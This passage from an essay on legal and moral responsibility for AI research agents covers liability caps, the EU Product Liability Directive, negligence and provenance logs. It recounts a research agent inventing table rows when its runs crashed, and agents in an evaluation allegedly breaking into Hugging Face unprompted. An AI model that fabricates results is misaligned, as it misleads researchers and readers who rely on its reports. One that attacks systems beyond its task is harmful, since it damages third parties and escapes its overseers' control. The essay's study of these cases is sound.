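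*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which describes another research agent, takes a similar position. It says researchers remain responsible for disclosing what the agent did and for deciding whether its work is fit to submit. It also calls for watermarks on generated papers and records of where generated code and text came from. It concedes that the agent's own checks may miss errors in method or reward unintended shortcuts. Researchers cannot easily add records and watermarks if the agent's builder has not provided for them. Asking a scientist to check an agent's work seems fair, but much less so if the builder has not given her the means.

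Terms of this kind complicate King's fourth criterion, formal duties. Such duties are a good guide to responsibility when a fair process assigns them, but here the company wrote the contract. If a company can empty its own cell in the map by telling users to check everything, formal duty should count for less than the other three criteria. The clause is also evidence of what the company knows, because a company that tells every user to check for errors evidently expects some.

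The terms may also limit what the lab can recover. OpenAI's 2024 terms capped its liability to an individual user at $100 or the amount paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was larger. Under a similar cap, a lab that had paid $1,500 for 100 papers could recover at most $1,500, even if it had agreed to pay the other group $25,000 for 500 hours of wasted work at $50 an hour.

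The other group never accepted these terms, so the terms do not normally bind it. But it also has no contract with either company to sue under, so it must look for some other legal claim.

### Does product liability cover a false paper?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An agent builder that sells its software could therefore count as a manufacturer, and so could a company that supplies a model as a component. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

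The directive almost certainly does not cover the loss caused by the fabricated table. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The other group lost three months of paid work. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and under the directive's recitals it does not by itself give rise to liability. Information is also not a product under the recitals, so the paper and its false rows are not products, although the software that produced them may be.

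The answer could change if somebody were hurt. Suppose the fabricated rows had been in a paper on a drug's dose, and a patient was injured after a doctor relied on them. The directive covers that kind of damage, but the patient would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. It would be hard to trace the injury back through the doctor, the journal and the scientist to the agent, although the directive lets courts presume some of these facts in difficult cases.

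The agent builder could not rely on its usual terms, because the directive does not allow manufacturers to exclude liability by contract. The scientist's failure to check would not reduce what the builder owed the patient either. The builder might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the agent, which is generally a defence under the directive. That would be hard to argue for an agent released in 2026, a year after researchers reported that agents invent results when their code fails. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the builders of many academic agents would not be liable under it.

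### Other routes to compensation

The other group could also sue for negligence. In English law this is difficult when the only loss is economic, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on its published accounts when buying shares. Readers of a scientific paper seem to be in a similar position, since the authors do not know who will rely on it or for what. A claim against the scientist would therefore be weak, and one against the companies behind her agent would probably be weaker.

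Tomašev and colleagues think most questions of liability for AI scientists would fit naturally into current practice. They mention product liability and the rule that an institution is liable for the negligence of its workforce. Under that rule, the scientist's university could have to pay for her carelessness. But an agent is not an employee, so if no person was negligent, the university has no negligence to answer for. The rule also does not help if the scientist owed the other group no legal duty.

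Current practice may well extend to AI scientists, but it mostly leaves readers to bear their own losses when they rely on a false paper, as it did with human fraud. Agents could make such losses much more common, which strengthens the case for a compensation fund.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without anyone having ordered it. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges, but has not yet proved, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

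The allegation relies on the distinction between a particular act and a kind of act. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI is responsible for this attack because an attack of this kind was foreseeable and better safeguards would have prevented it, even if OpenAI did not intend or predict this one. These two conditions are close to King's second and third criteria, and the same reasoning could apply to an agent builder that released its software without testing what happens after a crash.

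The case differs from the fabricated table in ways that favour the state. OpenAI trained the models and ran the evaluation itself, so it would fill nearly every role mapped for the fabricated table and could not point to a customer who should have been checking. Breaking into another company's systems is also a recognised legal wrong, whereas publishing a false result by mistake usually is not. California has the resources to bring a major case on behalf of the public, but no state is likely to sue because one research group lost three months. A victory for California would therefore make it harder for developers to say "we never told it to do that", but it might do little for people who rely on false papers.

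### What records can settle

Assigning responsibility depends on knowing what happened. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causing an outcome as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability, and tracing the causes as an effective first step towards assigning either. For AI-assisted science, King wants institutions to keep logs that are hard to tamper with and to record the model's version, important prompts, generated code, human changes, rejected alternatives and the checks people made. The amount of detail should depend on how much the AI contributed, so correcting spelling needs far less documentation than running an experiment.

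Such records of where a result came from are called provenance. The next table shows how far an inquiry into the two false rows could get with them.

| What the record shows | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs crashed and saved no measurements | The two rows have no basis | Whether the builder should have planned for this |
| The agent entered the numbers | The scientist did not type them in | Why the model produced them |
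| A check for missing data was switched off | Who switched it off, and when | Whether the builder should have allowed that |
| The scientist opened the draft but not the log | She did not make the check | Whether her workload left her time for it |

A single entry in the records can change how blame is divided. If the builder supplied a check for missing data and the lab turned it off to get papers faster, most of the builder's share of the blame moves to the lab. Tomašev and colleagues hope that reviewing detailed records can separate mistakes in designing work from mistakes in carrying it out. That would help with the fabricated table, where the training method and the plan to test it may have been sound.

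But the record cannot show how much testing a careful builder would have done, or how many drafts a reasonable lab would ask one scientist to approve. People have to argue for those standards, and regulators, journals or courts may have to set them.

Omissions are particularly hard to see in a log, because a check that nobody made leaves no entry. An investigator can find the lapse by comparing the log with a responsibility map, which shows who was supposed to check the table against the log. If the map never assigned that check to anyone, the investigator should ask who drew up the map.

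The most important evidence about the companies is probably in their own records, not the lab's. To find out whether the agent builder knew that its software filled in missing rows, the other group would need the builder's test results, its bug reports and perhaps its emails. The EU directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case, but only in claims for compensation under the directive, which does not cover three months of lost work.
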